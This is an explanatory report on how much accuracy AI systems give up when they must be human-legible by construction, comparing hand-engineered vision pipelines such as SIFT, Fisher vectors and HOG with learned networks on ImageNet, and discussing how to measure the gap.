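# How much capability is lost when AI systems must be human-legible by construction

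## What does "legible by construction" mean, and how can its cost be measured?

An AI system is legible by construction when people can follow how it reaches its outputs by reading the system itself, without a separate explanation produced afterwards. Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which are shaped by training on data, and even their developers cannot read them the way a programmer reads code. Some proposals for safer AI would require legible systems, and the most extreme would require systems written entirely as ordinary program code. The capability lost is the performance developers give up, on the same task and the same test, to meet such a requirement.

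Some loss of capability can be worth accepting for legibility because a good test score can hide a fault that a reader of the model would catch. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, retells the case of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that kept them alive. Test data from the same hospitals would not expose the problem. A doctor who could read in the model that asthma lowered the predicted risk would spot it at once.

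Lipton also gives reasons not to sacrifice capability for legibility. If trust means only confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model need not be interpretable, and building transparent models to win doctors' trust might hinder improvements in health care. Researchers disagree about whether legibility reduces accuracy at all. *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) describes two camps. One expects simpler models to be less accurate. The other accepts the trade-off in theory but thinks it seldom appears in practice, largely because nobody measures interpretability objectively. Both could be right about different tasks.

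### Features, classifiers, weights and networks

A program that identifies photographs of basketballs receives each photograph as a grid of numbers that record the colour of every pixel. A feature is any quantity the program computes from those numbers, such as the share of orange pixels or the roundness of the largest outline. A classifier takes features and returns a label. The simplest useful kind, a linear classifier, multiplies each feature by a number called a weight, adds up the products, and returns "basketball" if the total passes a threshold.

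A training procedure runs the classifier on examples with known answers and adjusts its weights to reduce the errors, so nobody has to choose the weights by hand. The resulting weights are called trained weights.

A neural network stacks many such sums in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple fixed function (for instance, turning negative totals into zero) and passes the result to the next layer. Training sets the weights in all the layers together, and there may be billions. Training therefore also determines the network's internal features, which have no names. In a hand-engineered pipeline, by contrast, people write the rules that compute the features, and training usually adjusts only a simple classifier at the end.

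The later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* shows why this matters. If the only orange objects in a dataset are basketballs, a classifier may learn to label every orange object a basketball and still score well on new images from the same source. In a linear classifier with a feature named "share of orange pixels", the mistake is visible as one large weight. In a network, the same mistake may be spread over thousands of weights.

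### Designed, readable, followable

A system may have parts that people designed, parts that people can read, or a computation that people can follow as a whole. These properties are easy to confuse, but a system can have one without the others.

Lipton's terms cover most senses of "legible by construction", but not human authorship. A model is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. It is simulatable if a person could work through every step from the input and parameters to the prediction in a reasonable time. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Training provably converges to a unique solution for linear models, but there is no comparable guarantee for deep networks.

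Suppose an engineer writes a pedestrian detector that cuts each image into 100 squares, counts the edges in each square at ten different angles, and feeds the resulting 1,000 counts to a linear classifier. The engineer designed the counting rule, a person can read any single count ("near-vertical edges, bottom left"), and the training is well understood. But the result is a sum of 1,000 products, which is too many for anyone to hold in mind, and nobody can say why slanting edges in square 46 should carry a weight of −0.3. A decision tree, by contrast, is a model that asks a chain of yes-or-no questions. If a tree asks only three questions about a patient, a nurse could work through it by hand, even if the questions were chosen by training rather than designed by a person.

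Human design is neither necessary nor sufficient for legibility. Lipton argues that linear models often need heavily hand-engineered features to approach the accuracy of deep networks, and that they lose their decomposability as a result. The accuracy of a hand-engineered computer vision pipeline may therefore overstate what such a pipeline could achieve if people had to be able to read all of it.

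Size matters as much as the type of model. Lipton counts neither linear models nor decision trees as intrinsically interpretable, since a deep enough tree can be harder to grasp than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) caps the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats any simulatable model as also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This does not always seem to hold, since a person could work through a network of six weights on paper without knowing what the weights stand for.

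Legibility also depends on the reader. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) call a function interpretable to a user if the user, given a translation of the function's inputs, reasons to the same output. In their toy example, the inputs describe a coloured zero or one as "is a one" and "is red", and the output means "is even". Someone told "not a one, not red" will answer "even", as the function does. The function is fully interpretable to that person if they agree with it on every input, and partly interpretable if they agree on only some.

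Checking this by trial is infeasible for images, because even a picture of 100 black-or-white pixels has 2^100 possible versions, about 10^30. Barbiero and colleagues therefore want models to pass their information through a small set of concepts that people can check. But naming a concept does not guarantee that people will understand it. Rossberg and colleagues imagine a bank that rejects a loan because the applicant's "character" is too low. This explanation helps only an applicant who knows what "character" measures.

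### Explanations after the fact

Developers could instead train the most accurate network they can and explain it later. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) calls methods that do this post-hoc, and calls methods that build the structure into the model's design intrinsic. Post-hoc methods are attractive because they leave the network's accuracy unchanged.

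An explanation of a black-box model is usually a separate model that should reproduce most of the original's behaviour, which leaves room for error, as Rudin (2018) points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) concludes that most available methods are at best reliable near a single input and misleading about the model as a whole. Lipton gives the example of saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence an output and may look very different after a single pixel is moved. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, add that a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal values, can show that some information is present there without showing that the network uses it. Their company, Guide Labs, builds interpretable models, but the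 point holds regardless.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) provides evidence against Rudin's advice for routine prediction. It turned explanations of an opaque model back into predictors and scored them. The opaque model reached an AUC of 0.917, meaning that it ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 91.7% of the time. A readable model that adds up one smooth curve per input reached 0.900. The predictors rebuilt from explanations came close to the opaque model, so on those datasets a user could keep the extra accuracy and give up little insight. This evidence is weaker for safety work, where the worry is the rare input on which the explanation and the model disagree, because such inputs barely affect an average score.

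### Four ways to state the cost

Let L be the error rate of a legible system and N the error rate of a learned network on the same test. The difference in accuracy is L − N, in percentage points. The error ratio is L divided by N.

Lag in years measures how long ago learned networks first reached the legible system's present score. The research group Epoch AI uses the same kind of measure for a different gap, between AI models with downloadable weights and closed models. In May 2026 it put that gap at four months, or 8 points, on its general capability index. For cyber tasks, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gave six to seven months in October. The lag therefore depends on the task and on how fast the leading systems are improving.

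The compute penalty is how many times more computation a legible model needs to match an ordinary one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) formally defines this kind of ratio between two methods. If method A reaches some performance with computation C, and method A′ reaches the same performance with C/f(C), then f(C) is the advantage of A′. The compute penalty is f(C) when A is the legible design and A′ is the ordinary one.

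The compute penalty can change with the level of performance required. Gundlach and colleagues compared LSTMs, an older type of language network, with the transformers that replaced them. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a lower level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The penalty may be infinite for a hand-engineered pipeline, because a fixed rule for counting edges returns the same counts no matter how many processors run it.

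These measures can point in opposite directions. The numbers below are invented.

| Year | Legible system's errors | Learned network's errors | Difference | Error ratio | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 10 points | 1.3 | unknown |
| 4 | 30% | 15% | 15 points | 2 | 4 years |
| 8 | 20% | 5% | 15 points | 4 | about 5 years |
| 12 | 12% | 2% | 10 points | 6 | about 7 years |

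Between years 4 and 8 the difference levels off while the error ratio doubles. By year 12 the difference is back to 10 points, so someone could fairly report that the gap has narrowed, but the ratio has reached 6 and the lag has grown. The ratio rises whenever the better system removes a larger proportion of its errors than the other does. In the last four years the network removed 60% of its errors and the legible system removed 40%. The difference can never exceed the legible system's error rate, so it has to shrink once that rate gets low.

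In epidemiology, the difference between two groups' rates can shrink while their ratio grows. Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015), in *Measuring health disparities*, cite infant deaths in the United States, where the gap between Black and White infants fell from 17.1 to 9.1 per 1,000 births between 1950 and 1988, while the ratio of the two death rates rose from 1.64 to 2.07. The choice of measure also affects how readers judge a trend. Harper, King and Young (2013), in *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends*, showed 40 students death rates in which the difference stayed constant and the ratio rose. The share of answers that inequality had increased went from 30% to 65% among students who then saw a graph of the ratio, and stayed at 35% among those who saw a graph of the difference.

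Which measure to use depends on the purpose. People affected by the mistakes should care about the difference, because a gap of ten percentage points means 100,000 extra mistakes per million images in both year 0 and year 12. The ratio is better for judging whether legible methods are keeping pace.

However, the ratio is unreliable when errors are few. On a test of 1,000 images, 20 errors against 10 gives a ratio of 2, but the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to about 4. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a test saturated when the differences between top scores are small relative to this kind of uncertainty. Saturated tests reveal little about how much capability is lost, whichever measure is used.

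### Why vision, and what a fair comparison holds fixed

The cleanest way to isolate the capability lost to legibility is to change only the legibility. Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained one copy of a small language model on the plain text and another, in the same way, only on lists of simple facts, such as "girl IsA child", which an auditor can check line by line.

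The readable version scored 89.7% on an easy test, 1.9 points below the text version, so its error rate was about 1.2 times as high. On a harder test, whose questions people had written to defeat strong text models, it scored 9 to 14 points below the text version. Adding about 600,000 training examples recovered only 0.6 points on the harder test, so a shortage of data does not explain the loss. The readable version is still only partly legible, because one neural network extracts the facts and another weighs them. The experiment therefore measures the accuracy lost by making the input readable, not by making the whole computation easy to follow.

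In computer vision, hand-engineered pipelines and learned networks competed for years on the same images under the same scoring, including in ImageNet, the object-recognition contest that learned networks came to dominate. The two have too little in common to form such a controlled pair, but experts had already spent years improving the hand-engineered pipelines when learned networks overtook them. This matters because a poor result would prove little if nobody had seriously tried to build a good legible system.

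A fair comparison matches the two systems in training data, computation, engineering effort and date. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) sets a similar standard for measuring the value of an improvement to a model: where possible, the two models should share an architecture and training method, apart from their size, data and the improvement itself.

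When comparing legible systems with others, it is easy to overlook differences in date and tuning effort. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that matching AlexNet, a 2012 vision network, took 44 times less computation seven years later. Comparing a legible pipeline from 2012 with a network from 2019 would count all of that progress as capability lost to legibility. The figure also depends on how well the starting point was tuned. If AlexNet's developers had stopped training it after 62 passes through the data, the gain would have been 30-fold.

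Comparing systems at equal data and computation can understate the capability lost to legibility, however. Learned networks keep improving as both grow, while a hand-engineered pipeline with a small classifier at the end soon stops improving. A developer who chooses the pipeline therefore also gives up some ability to benefit from more data. The equal comparison measures the capability lost to the design itself at a given level of data and computation. A developer choosing today faces the gap between the best available systems of each kind, which is probably larger.

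## How did hand-engineered vision pipelines work, and how much of them could a person read?

Before learned networks took over, most programs that recognised objects in photographs followed a fixed series of steps. Rules written by engineers summarised small patches of the photograph as lists of numbers called descriptors. Other rules combined thousands of descriptors into one long list for the whole photograph, and a simple trained classifier turned that list into a label. Csurka, Dance and Humenberger (2018), in *From handcrafted to deep local features*, write that these combined descriptors were the most widely used representation for image classification for over a decade.

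A team from Xerox Research Centre Europe (XRCE) built one of the best of these pipelines, which ImageNet (2011) lists as that year's classification winner. The steps below follow a photograph of a horse through the team's 2010 entry. The 2011 winner worked the same way but with longer lists.

### From pixels to descriptors

The pipeline takes patches from the photograph at regular intervals and at several sizes. It then uses a rule called SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform) to turn each patch into a descriptor, which records how brightness changes across the patch. Suppose a pixel's left neighbour has brightness 50, its right neighbour has brightness 60, and the pixels above and below it both have brightness 80. Brightness rises by 10 from left to right and does not change vertically, so the pixel's gradient has strength 10 and points right.

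Lecture slides from the University of Washington (2014) describe the other steps. SIFT computes a gradient at each point of a 16 by 16 grid and gives more weight to points near the centre. It then divides the grid into 16 equal squares, sorts the gradients in each square into eight directions and adds up the strengths in each direction. This gives eight totals per square, or 128 numbers in all. A person can read any of these numbers. For example, a large "upward" total in the bottom-left square means that the square contains a strong horizontal edge with the brighter side on top.

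SIFT involves no training. Lowe (2004), in *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints*, designed it to match the same spot in different views of an object, despite changes in viewpoint, lighting and noise. Adding up gradients over a square helps because a small shift of the object barely changes the totals.

A photograph's descriptors can contain more numbers than the photograph itself. In *High-Dimensional Signature Compression for Large-Scale Image Classification*, Sánchez and Perronnin shrank large photographs to 100,000 pixels, or 300,000 colour values. Their most accurate system then took about 10,000 patches from each photograph, which gave about 1.28 million SIFT numbers.

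### From descriptors to a Fisher vector

XRCE next cut each descriptor from 128 numbers to 64 with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the combinations of the 128 numbers that vary most across a large set of descriptors and keeps the top 64. Each new number is a weighted sum of all 128 original numbers, so it no longer corresponds to one direction in one square.

The team then compared the horse's descriptors with a Gaussian mixture, a statistical model that treats descriptors from all kinds of photographs as K overlapping clouds of points, called Gaussians. Gaussian k has a centre μₖ and a spread σₖ for each of the D numbers in a descriptor, and a weight wₖ, the share of all descriptors it accounts for. A fitting algorithm, which needs no labels, repeatedly estimates how likely each descriptor is to belong to each Gaussian, then moves and resizes the Gaussians to match. Sánchez,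 Perronnin and Mensink (2010), in *Improved Fisher Vector for Large Scale Image Classification*, fitted 256 Gaussians to a million descriptors. One Gaussian might cover patches of grass and another sharp vertical edges, but nobody chooses or names them.

The Fisher vector measures how one photograph's patches depart from the general model. Suppose the photograph has T descriptors, and let γₜ(k) be the probability that descriptor xₜ belongs to Gaussian k. Each Gaussian then contributes two terms:

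mean term = 1/(T√wₖ) × Σₜ γₜ(k) (xₜ − μₖ)/σₖ

variance term = 1/(T√(2wₖ)) × Σₜ γₜ(k) [(xₜ − μₖ)²/σₖ² − 1]

The formulas apply separately to each of the D numbers in a descriptor, so each term is a list of D numbers. The mean term gives the direction from the centre of the cloud to the photograph's patches. The variance term is positive if the patches are further from the centre than usual and negative if they are closer. *Image Classification with the Fisher Vector* (Sánchez, Perronnin and colleagues, 2013) derives both terms from the general model's likelihood. Together they describe how the centres and spreads would have to change for the model to fit this photograph better.

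In an invented example, a descriptor is a single number, and one Gaussian has centre 10, spread 2 and weight 0.25. A photograph has four patches, and it is certain that two of them, with values 12 and 14, belong to this Gaussian and the other two do not. The values 12 and 14 lie one and two spreads above the centre, so the mean term is (1 + 2)/(4 × √0.25) = 1.5. The variance term is (0 + 3)/(4 × √0.5), or about 1.06.

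With K Gaussians and D numbers in each term, the Fisher vector has 2KD numbers, or 32,768 when K = 256 and D = 64.

The sums over patches discard the patches' positions. To keep a rough layout, XRCE computed a separate Fisher vector for each of eight regions. Sánchez and Perronnin describe such a set, consisting of the whole photograph, three horizontal strips and four quarters. Joined end to end, the eight vectors contain 2 × 256 × 64 × 8 = 262,144 numbers. *Return of the Devil in the Details* (2014) describes a more compact alternative, which appends each patch's two coordinates to its descriptor.

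The pipeline then replaces each number in the vector with the square root of its absolute value, keeping the original sign, and scales the vector to a standard length. The scaling makes a small horse in a large field more comparable to a horse that fills the frame. Sánchez and colleagues report that a linear classifier needs both adjustments to be competitive. They also admit that their derivation assumes patches are independent of each other, which is generally false, especially when patches overlap. The derivation therefore motivates the Fisher vector, but the main reason to use it is its accuracy in tests.

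### One classifier for each label

In the last step, a separate linear classifier scores the photograph for each class. The horse classifier has one trained weight for each of the 262,144 numbers. The contest had 1,000 classes, so the pipeline had about 262 million trained weights for SIFT alone. PCA and the Gaussian mixture add only about 41,000 fitted numbers, so the classifiers held over 99.9% of the numbers that came from data. The learned network that won in 2012 had 60 million parameters, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014).

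The 2011 winner was probably even larger. Sánchez and Perronnin's most accurate system used 1,024 Gaussians and four regions, which gives 2 × 1,024 × 64 × 4 = 524,288 numbers per image. *LSVRC Winners 2010* (Weilin, 2016), a summary of the winning team's slides, also gives a length of about half a million. The system ran a second copy of the pipeline on colour descriptors and averaged the two results. With 1,000 classes, the two copies together have just over a billion trained weights, about 17 times as many as the 2012 network.

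These counts show that "hand-engineered" describes the rules for computing features, not most of the numbers behind a decision. They do not show that the pipeline was harder to understand than the network. Every classifier weight in the pipeline multiplies one number, and the product is added directly to the total. A weight in an early layer of the network affects the output only through all the later layers, so its effect depends on many other weights.

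### Detection with HOG and deformable parts

A detector has to determine what an object is and where it is. Many hand-engineered detectors used histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which Dalal and Triggs introduced in 2005 and applied to finding pedestrians. HOG works much like SIFT but covers a whole window instead of a small patch.

The standard pedestrian detector takes a window of 64 by 128 pixels as input. HOG divides the window into cells of 8 by 8 pixels and adds up the strength of the gradients in each of nine directions within each cell. It then groups the cells into overlapping blocks of four and rescales the totals within each block to reduce the effect of shadows and uneven light. With 105 blocks, four cells per block and nine directions, the window becomes 3,780 numbers. Engineers designed all of these steps by hand, and training sets only the weights of a linear classifier,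 one for each number. The program slides the window over the photograph at many scales and returns a box wherever the classifier's score is high enough.

HOG's weights are much easier to read than the Fisher vector pipeline's. Each weight belongs to one edge direction in one small area of the window, so an engineer can draw the weights as a picture and check whether they trace the outline of a person.

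A single rigid template works badly when people bend or turn. The deformable part model, which Felzenszwalb and colleagues described in 2010, adds smaller templates that can move. A coarse root template covers the whole object, and several part templates cover pieces of it at twice the resolution. All of them are grids of weights on HOG features. For each position of the root, the program looks for the best place for each part:

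score = root match + the sum over parts of (part match − displacement penalty)

Suppose a part's match with the photograph scores 0.6 at its usual position and 1.5 two cells to the left, where the penalty is 0.4. The program moves the part, because 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1 is more than 0.6.

The designers choose the HOG rule, the number of parts and the form of the penalty, while training sets the templates, the usual position of each part and how steeply the penalty rises. The training photographs have a box around each whole object but no marks for the parts, so training has to alternate between placing the parts with the current weights and adjusting the weights to suit those placements. The output is a list of boxes with scores, and an engineer can also see where the model placed each part. But the parts have no names, and part 3 of a "person" model might cover a shoulder and some of the background.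 Russakovsky and colleagues record that two teams used the deformable part model to locate objects in the 2012 contest, where the winning network beat them.

### A shallow network with some layers set by hand

Lan, Yu and colleagues (2015) argue in *Local Handcrafted Features Are Convolutional Neural Networks* that hand-engineered pipelines and learned networks both repeat the same two operations, convolution and pooling. Convolution applies the same small grid of weights, called a filter, at every position and passes the result through a simple function. Pooling merges neighbouring results, for instance by adding them up.

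Lan and colleagues work through a version of HOG for video that ends in a count of "visual words", an older and simpler relative of the Fisher vector:

1. Two filters compute the horizontal and vertical gradients.
2. Eight more filters sort the gradients by direction, with negative results set to zero, as in many neural networks.
3. A pooling step adds up the results within small areas to form descriptors.
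4. A further set of filters, fitted to data without labels, compares each descriptor with typical ones.
5. A last pooling step adds up the results over the whole video.

This amounts to a network with three convolutions and two pooling steps. Some of the matches are approximate, but Lan and colleagues say Fisher vectors follow a similar procedure. They think the main difference is how the filters get their values. People set the filters in steps 1 and 2, and the filters in step 4 come from data, whereas an ordinary convolutional network learns all its filters by training on labelled examples.

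Comparing a pipeline with a network therefore means comparing a shallow system with hand-chosen early filters to a deeper system trained as a whole. Some of the difference in their scores may come from depth or training method rather than readability.

### What a person could read

The stages of these pipelines differ widely in how much of them people designed, can read and can follow.

| Stage | What sets its numbers or weights | Can a person read one of them? | Can a person follow the stage? |
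| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIFT | A rule that people wrote | Yes, as edge strength in one direction and one square | For one patch, but not for 10,000 |
| PCA | Fitting to unlabelled data | Hardly, because each number mixes 128 others | Only as arithmetic |
| Fisher vector | A formula that people chose, with Gaussians fitted to data | Only in relation to a Gaussian that has no name | The formula, but not 262,144 results |
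| Division into regions | People | Yes | Yes |
| Linear classifiers | Training on labels | Hardly | No |
| HOG template | A rule that people wrote, with trained weights | Yes | Partly, as a picture |
| Deformable part model | As for HOG, with trained positions for the parts | Mostly, though the parts have no names | Partly, through the placement of the parts |

A competent programmer could reimplement the pipeline from the published papers and explain what every line of code does, but would learn little from reading the weights. A typical entry would be something like "0.02 times the variance of component 41 among patches of type 187 in the top strip". At one weight per second, reading through the horse classifier once would take 73 hours, and reading the classifiers for all 1,000 classes would take more than eight years.

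Readable procedures have some value. *A practical guide to CNNs and Fisher Vectors for image instance retrieval* (Chandrasekhar, Lin and colleagues, 2015) tested how well different systems find pictures of the same object from a rotated query photograph. One type of Fisher vector turns every patch to a standard orientation before describing it, and it performed well. Another type describes upright patches on a regular grid, as classification pipelines usually did, and it performed worse than the learned networks. An engineer could have predicted the difference between the two Fisher vectors from their design alone.

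But reading the procedure does not reveal what the classifier has learned from its data. In the basketball example, the mistake was visible because the feature behind it had a name. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found a real mistake of the same kind in a Fisher vector classifier whose weights had not revealed it.

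The classifier recognised horses in PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used set of 9,963 photographs, with excellent test accuracy. Lapuschkin and colleagues divided its score for a photograph among the pixels and displayed the result as a heatmap. For some horse photographs, the heatmap was brightest in the lower left corner, on a tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed. Cutting out the tag made the evidence for "horse" much weaker, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse".

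A learned network trained on the same photographs barely changed its output when the tag was removed. But it recognised some aeroplanes by the padding the researchers had added to make the pictures square. Manual inspection of the heatmaps missed this fault, and only an automated analysis of the whole dataset found it.

The horse classifier is strong evidence against treating these pipelines as legible. The fault was simple, it affected a large share of one class, and the photographs were public. Yet people found it only with an explanation produced after the fact, which a system that is legible by construction should not need. The study did not try to read the weights, so a determined effort to do so might have found the tag.

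The designers took the square root of each number in the Fisher vector because it made the classifier more accurate, but it also made the classifier less legible. Each number in a raw Fisher vector is a sum over patches, and a linear classifier takes a weighted sum of those numbers. Without the square root, the score would split exactly into one contribution from each patch, and anyone could check whether the patches in the lower left corner contributed most of the score. The square root breaks this exact split because the root of a sum is not the sum of the roots.

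### Does the historical gap understate the cost?

Since these pipelines were only partly legible, the historical gap between pipelines and networks may understate the cost of full legibility.

Sánchez and Perronnin provide some evidence on this point, although they were studying storage and accuracy. Increasing the number of Gaussians from 16 to 256 lengthened the Fisher vector from 2,048 to 32,768 numbers. With 1,000 classes, the share of photographs whose true label was among the first five guesses rose from 32.7% to 46.2%. Using eight image regions made the vector eight times as long, and the share reached 56.1%, even after heavy compression.

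With only ten classes, the shortest vector scored 97.5% and the longest 98.2%. Five random guesses among ten classes would include the right one half the time, so this 0.7-point gap does not show that shortening the vector does little harm when there are few classes. The shortest vector made about 1.4 times as many errors as the longest, compared with 1.25 times as many on 1,000 classes.

Shorter vectors also gained less from extra data. In a separate test with Flickr photographs, Sánchez and Perronnin raised the number of training images from 45,000 to 926,000. Average precision, a measure of how well a system ranks the right photographs first, rose by 5.3 points with 256 Gaussians and only 0.6 points with 16. If a readable system has to be small, it may lose more as datasets grow. Even the shortest vector in these tests had 2,048 numbers, far more than a person could hold in mind.

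Nobody designed these pipelines to be readable, so they may not show the best that legible design can do. Csurka and colleagues distinguish features that should have a specific meaning, such as edges that correspond to roads in aerial photographs, from features for recognising objects, which don't need one because the classifier uses only their statistics. An engineer who wanted a readable horse detector probably wouldn't have started by combining 128 meaningful numbers into 64 that are hard to interpret.

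Sánchez and Perronnin considered a design that sounds more readable. Other researchers had scored each photograph against a list of concepts and passed only those scores to the final classifier. Sánchez and Perronnin decided against this because every concept needs its own classifier, and one such system learned 2,659 concepts to distinguish 256 classes. Their objection was to the amount of computation, so it leaves open how accurate such a system could have been with as much effort behind it. The concept classifiers would also have needed features of their own, and if those were Fisher vectors, the concept classifiers would have had unreadable weights too.

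The gap still seems more likely to understate the cost than to overstate it. The engineers at XRCE could use any component that improved their score, readable or not, so a fully readable system would have had to match their score with fewer options. An overlooked readable design could have done so, but it would have had to beat methods that many experts had spent years tuning for accuracy alone.

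## How large was the gap on object recognition, and did it grow?

In 2012, the best hand-engineered pipeline in the ImageNet contest got 26.2% of the test photographs wrong, and the best learned network got 16.4% wrong. By 2017, the best network got 2.3% wrong. The gap grew, but probably by less than these figures suggest, because most researchers stopped improving hand-engineered pipelines after 2012. The best pipeline made 1.6 times as many errors as the best network in 2012 and 1.9 times as many in 2013, the last year with strong entries of both kinds.

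### The contest and its results

The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge ran every year from 2010 to 2017. In its main task, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. Each team received about 1.2 million labelled photographs for training, and the organisers tested its program on at least 100,000 others. Russakovsky and colleagues say that the photographs came from Flickr and other search engines and that paid online workers checked the labels. PASCAL VOC, the contest ImageNet was modelled on, had 20 classes and about 20,000 photographs in 2010. It had a single class for dogs, while ImageNet had 120 breeds from 2012.

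Every photograph has one official label, even if it shows several objects. A photograph labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, so a program that recognizes both could still name the wrong one. The rules therefore allowed five guesses. Top-5 error is the share of photographs for which none of the five matches the label, and random guessing would give 99.5%.

The table shows the lowest top-5 error for each kind of system, among systems trained only on the photographs the contest supplied. A dash marks a year without a strong entry of that kind. The last two columns compare each year's network with the best pipeline of 2012, using unrounded figures.

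| Year | Best hand-engineered pipeline | Best learned network | Difference from the 2012 pipeline | Error ratio with the 2012 pipeline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | 28.2% | – | – | – |
| 2011 | 25.8% | – | – | – |
| 2012 | 26.2% | 16.4% | 9.8 points | 1.6 |
| 2013 | 22.4% | 11.7% | 14.4 points | 2.2 |
| 2014 | – | 6.7% | 19.5 points | 3.9 |
| 2015 | – | 3.6% | 22.6 points | 7.3 |
| 2016 | – | 3.0% | 23.2 points | 8.8 |
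| 2017 | – | 2.3% | 23.9 points | 11.6 |

The 2012 winner was AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built at the University of Toronto. Its lead was too large to be due to chance. Russakovsky and colleagues' 99.9% confidence intervals for the error rate were 16.0% to 16.8% for AlexNet and 25.7% to 26.7% for the runner-up, a Fisher vector pipeline from the University of Tokyo. Clarifai had the best network in 2013 and Google in 2014. In the official ImageNet results for the next three years, Microsoft Research came first in 2015 with an error of 3.57%, Trimps-Soushen reached 2.99% in 2016, and WMW reached 2.25% in 2017.

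The difference doubled between 2012 and 2014, from 9.8 to 19.5 percentage points. It grew by only 4.4 points over the next three years because it cannot exceed the pipeline's error rate of 26.2%. Improvements in networks since 2017 can have added at most another 2.3 points to the difference, but the error ratio tripled between 2014 and 2017.

But this calculation uses the same pipeline throughout, so the ratio rises only because networks improved. It would have risen just as much if a much better pipeline had existed in 2017 and nobody had entered it.

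### Did pipelines stop improving?

The errors of 28.2%, 25.8% and 26.2% in the first three contests are probably poor evidence that hand-engineering had reached its limit before AlexNet arrived, because the test changed. The organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 classes in 2011, and in 2012 they replaced 90 more with dog breeds, which are hard to tell apart. The Xerox team that won in 2011 entered again in 2012 with the French institute INRIA. Their summary for ImageNet (2012) reports that better training had improved their results by about 2% on validation photographs. Yet their contest error rose from 25.8% to 27.1%, so the 2012 test was probably harder.

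The test photographs then stayed the same until 2014, so the results for 2012 and 2013 are directly comparable. ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* (2013) includes three pipelines that beat the best one from 2012:

- The National University of Singapore scored 22.4% with what it called a traditional framework, which used a Gaussian mixture to describe each photograph, as Fisher vectors do.
- The University of Oxford scored 23.1% by feeding the output of one layer of Fisher vectors into another. Its best pipeline in 2012 had scored 27.0%.
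- The University of Tokyo scored 24.4% with a new version of its Fisher vector pipeline.

The best pipeline's error rate therefore fell by 14% in a year, while the best network's fell by 28%. The ratio of the pipeline's error rate to the network's rose from 1.6 to 1.9, and the difference from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points. This is evidence that the gap was widening, but it covers only one year.

If pipelines had kept removing 14% of their errors every year, their error would have been about 12% by 2017. The ratio would have been 5.3 instead of 11.6, and the difference just under 10 points, almost exactly the same as in 2012. This is only an illustration, because one year is thin evidence for a trend, but it shows how much of the 2017 gap could come from the lack of competition.

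It is also unclear whether pipelines could have kept improving while staying hand-engineered. The Oxford design, introduced in *Deep Fisher Networks for Large-Scale Image Classification*, borrowed the idea of stacking layers from neural networks. It also used the photographs' labels to train a step between the layers that shortened the vectors, so training determined more of the system than in an ordinary Fisher vector pipeline. If further improvement depended on changes like these, pipelines would have become harder for people to understand as they became more accurate.

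### Comparisons within a single team

In 2013, three teams each entered both a pipeline and a network. Comparing each team's two entries controls for the date, the training photographs and, to some extent, the engineers' skill.

| Team | Pipeline | Network | Error ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of Oxford | 23.1% | 17.7% | 1.3 |
| National University of Singapore | 22.4% | 15.0% | 1.5 |
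| IBM | 66.3% | 20.8% | 3.2 |

IBM's pipeline made about three times as many errors as Singapore's, so its ratio reflects a weak baseline more than it reflects hand-engineering. The other two ratios are more informative, and both are below 1.9, the ratio between the best pipeline and the best network from any team. Neither pair is perfectly matched. Singapore's network figure combines six networks, which makes networks look better, while Oxford used a single network with fewer filters than AlexNet.

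The ratios are lower partly because far more teams entered networks. The best of many attempts will usually beat the best of a few, even if the two methods are equally good on average. Networks also varied widely in quality. Teams from Orange Labs, the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and a research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security entered only networks and scored between 25.2% and 26.2%, worse than all three improved pipelines.

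The pipelines captured some information that the networks missed, or at least made different mistakes. When Oxford combined its pipeline with its network, the error fell from 17.7% to 15.2%, a reduction of about one-seventh. Adding the traditional framework to Singapore's six networks reduced their error from 15.0% to 14.0%. Combining the two methods improves accuracy, but the result is no easier for a person to understand than the networks it includes.

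### Data, computation and effort

Unequal training data does not explain AlexNet's lead in 2012, because the version with a 16.4% error rate used the same 1.28 million photographs as the pipelines. A version trained with extra photographs from the wider ImageNet collection had an error rate of 15.3%. The extra data lowered the error rate by 1.1 points, compared with a gap of 9.8 points.

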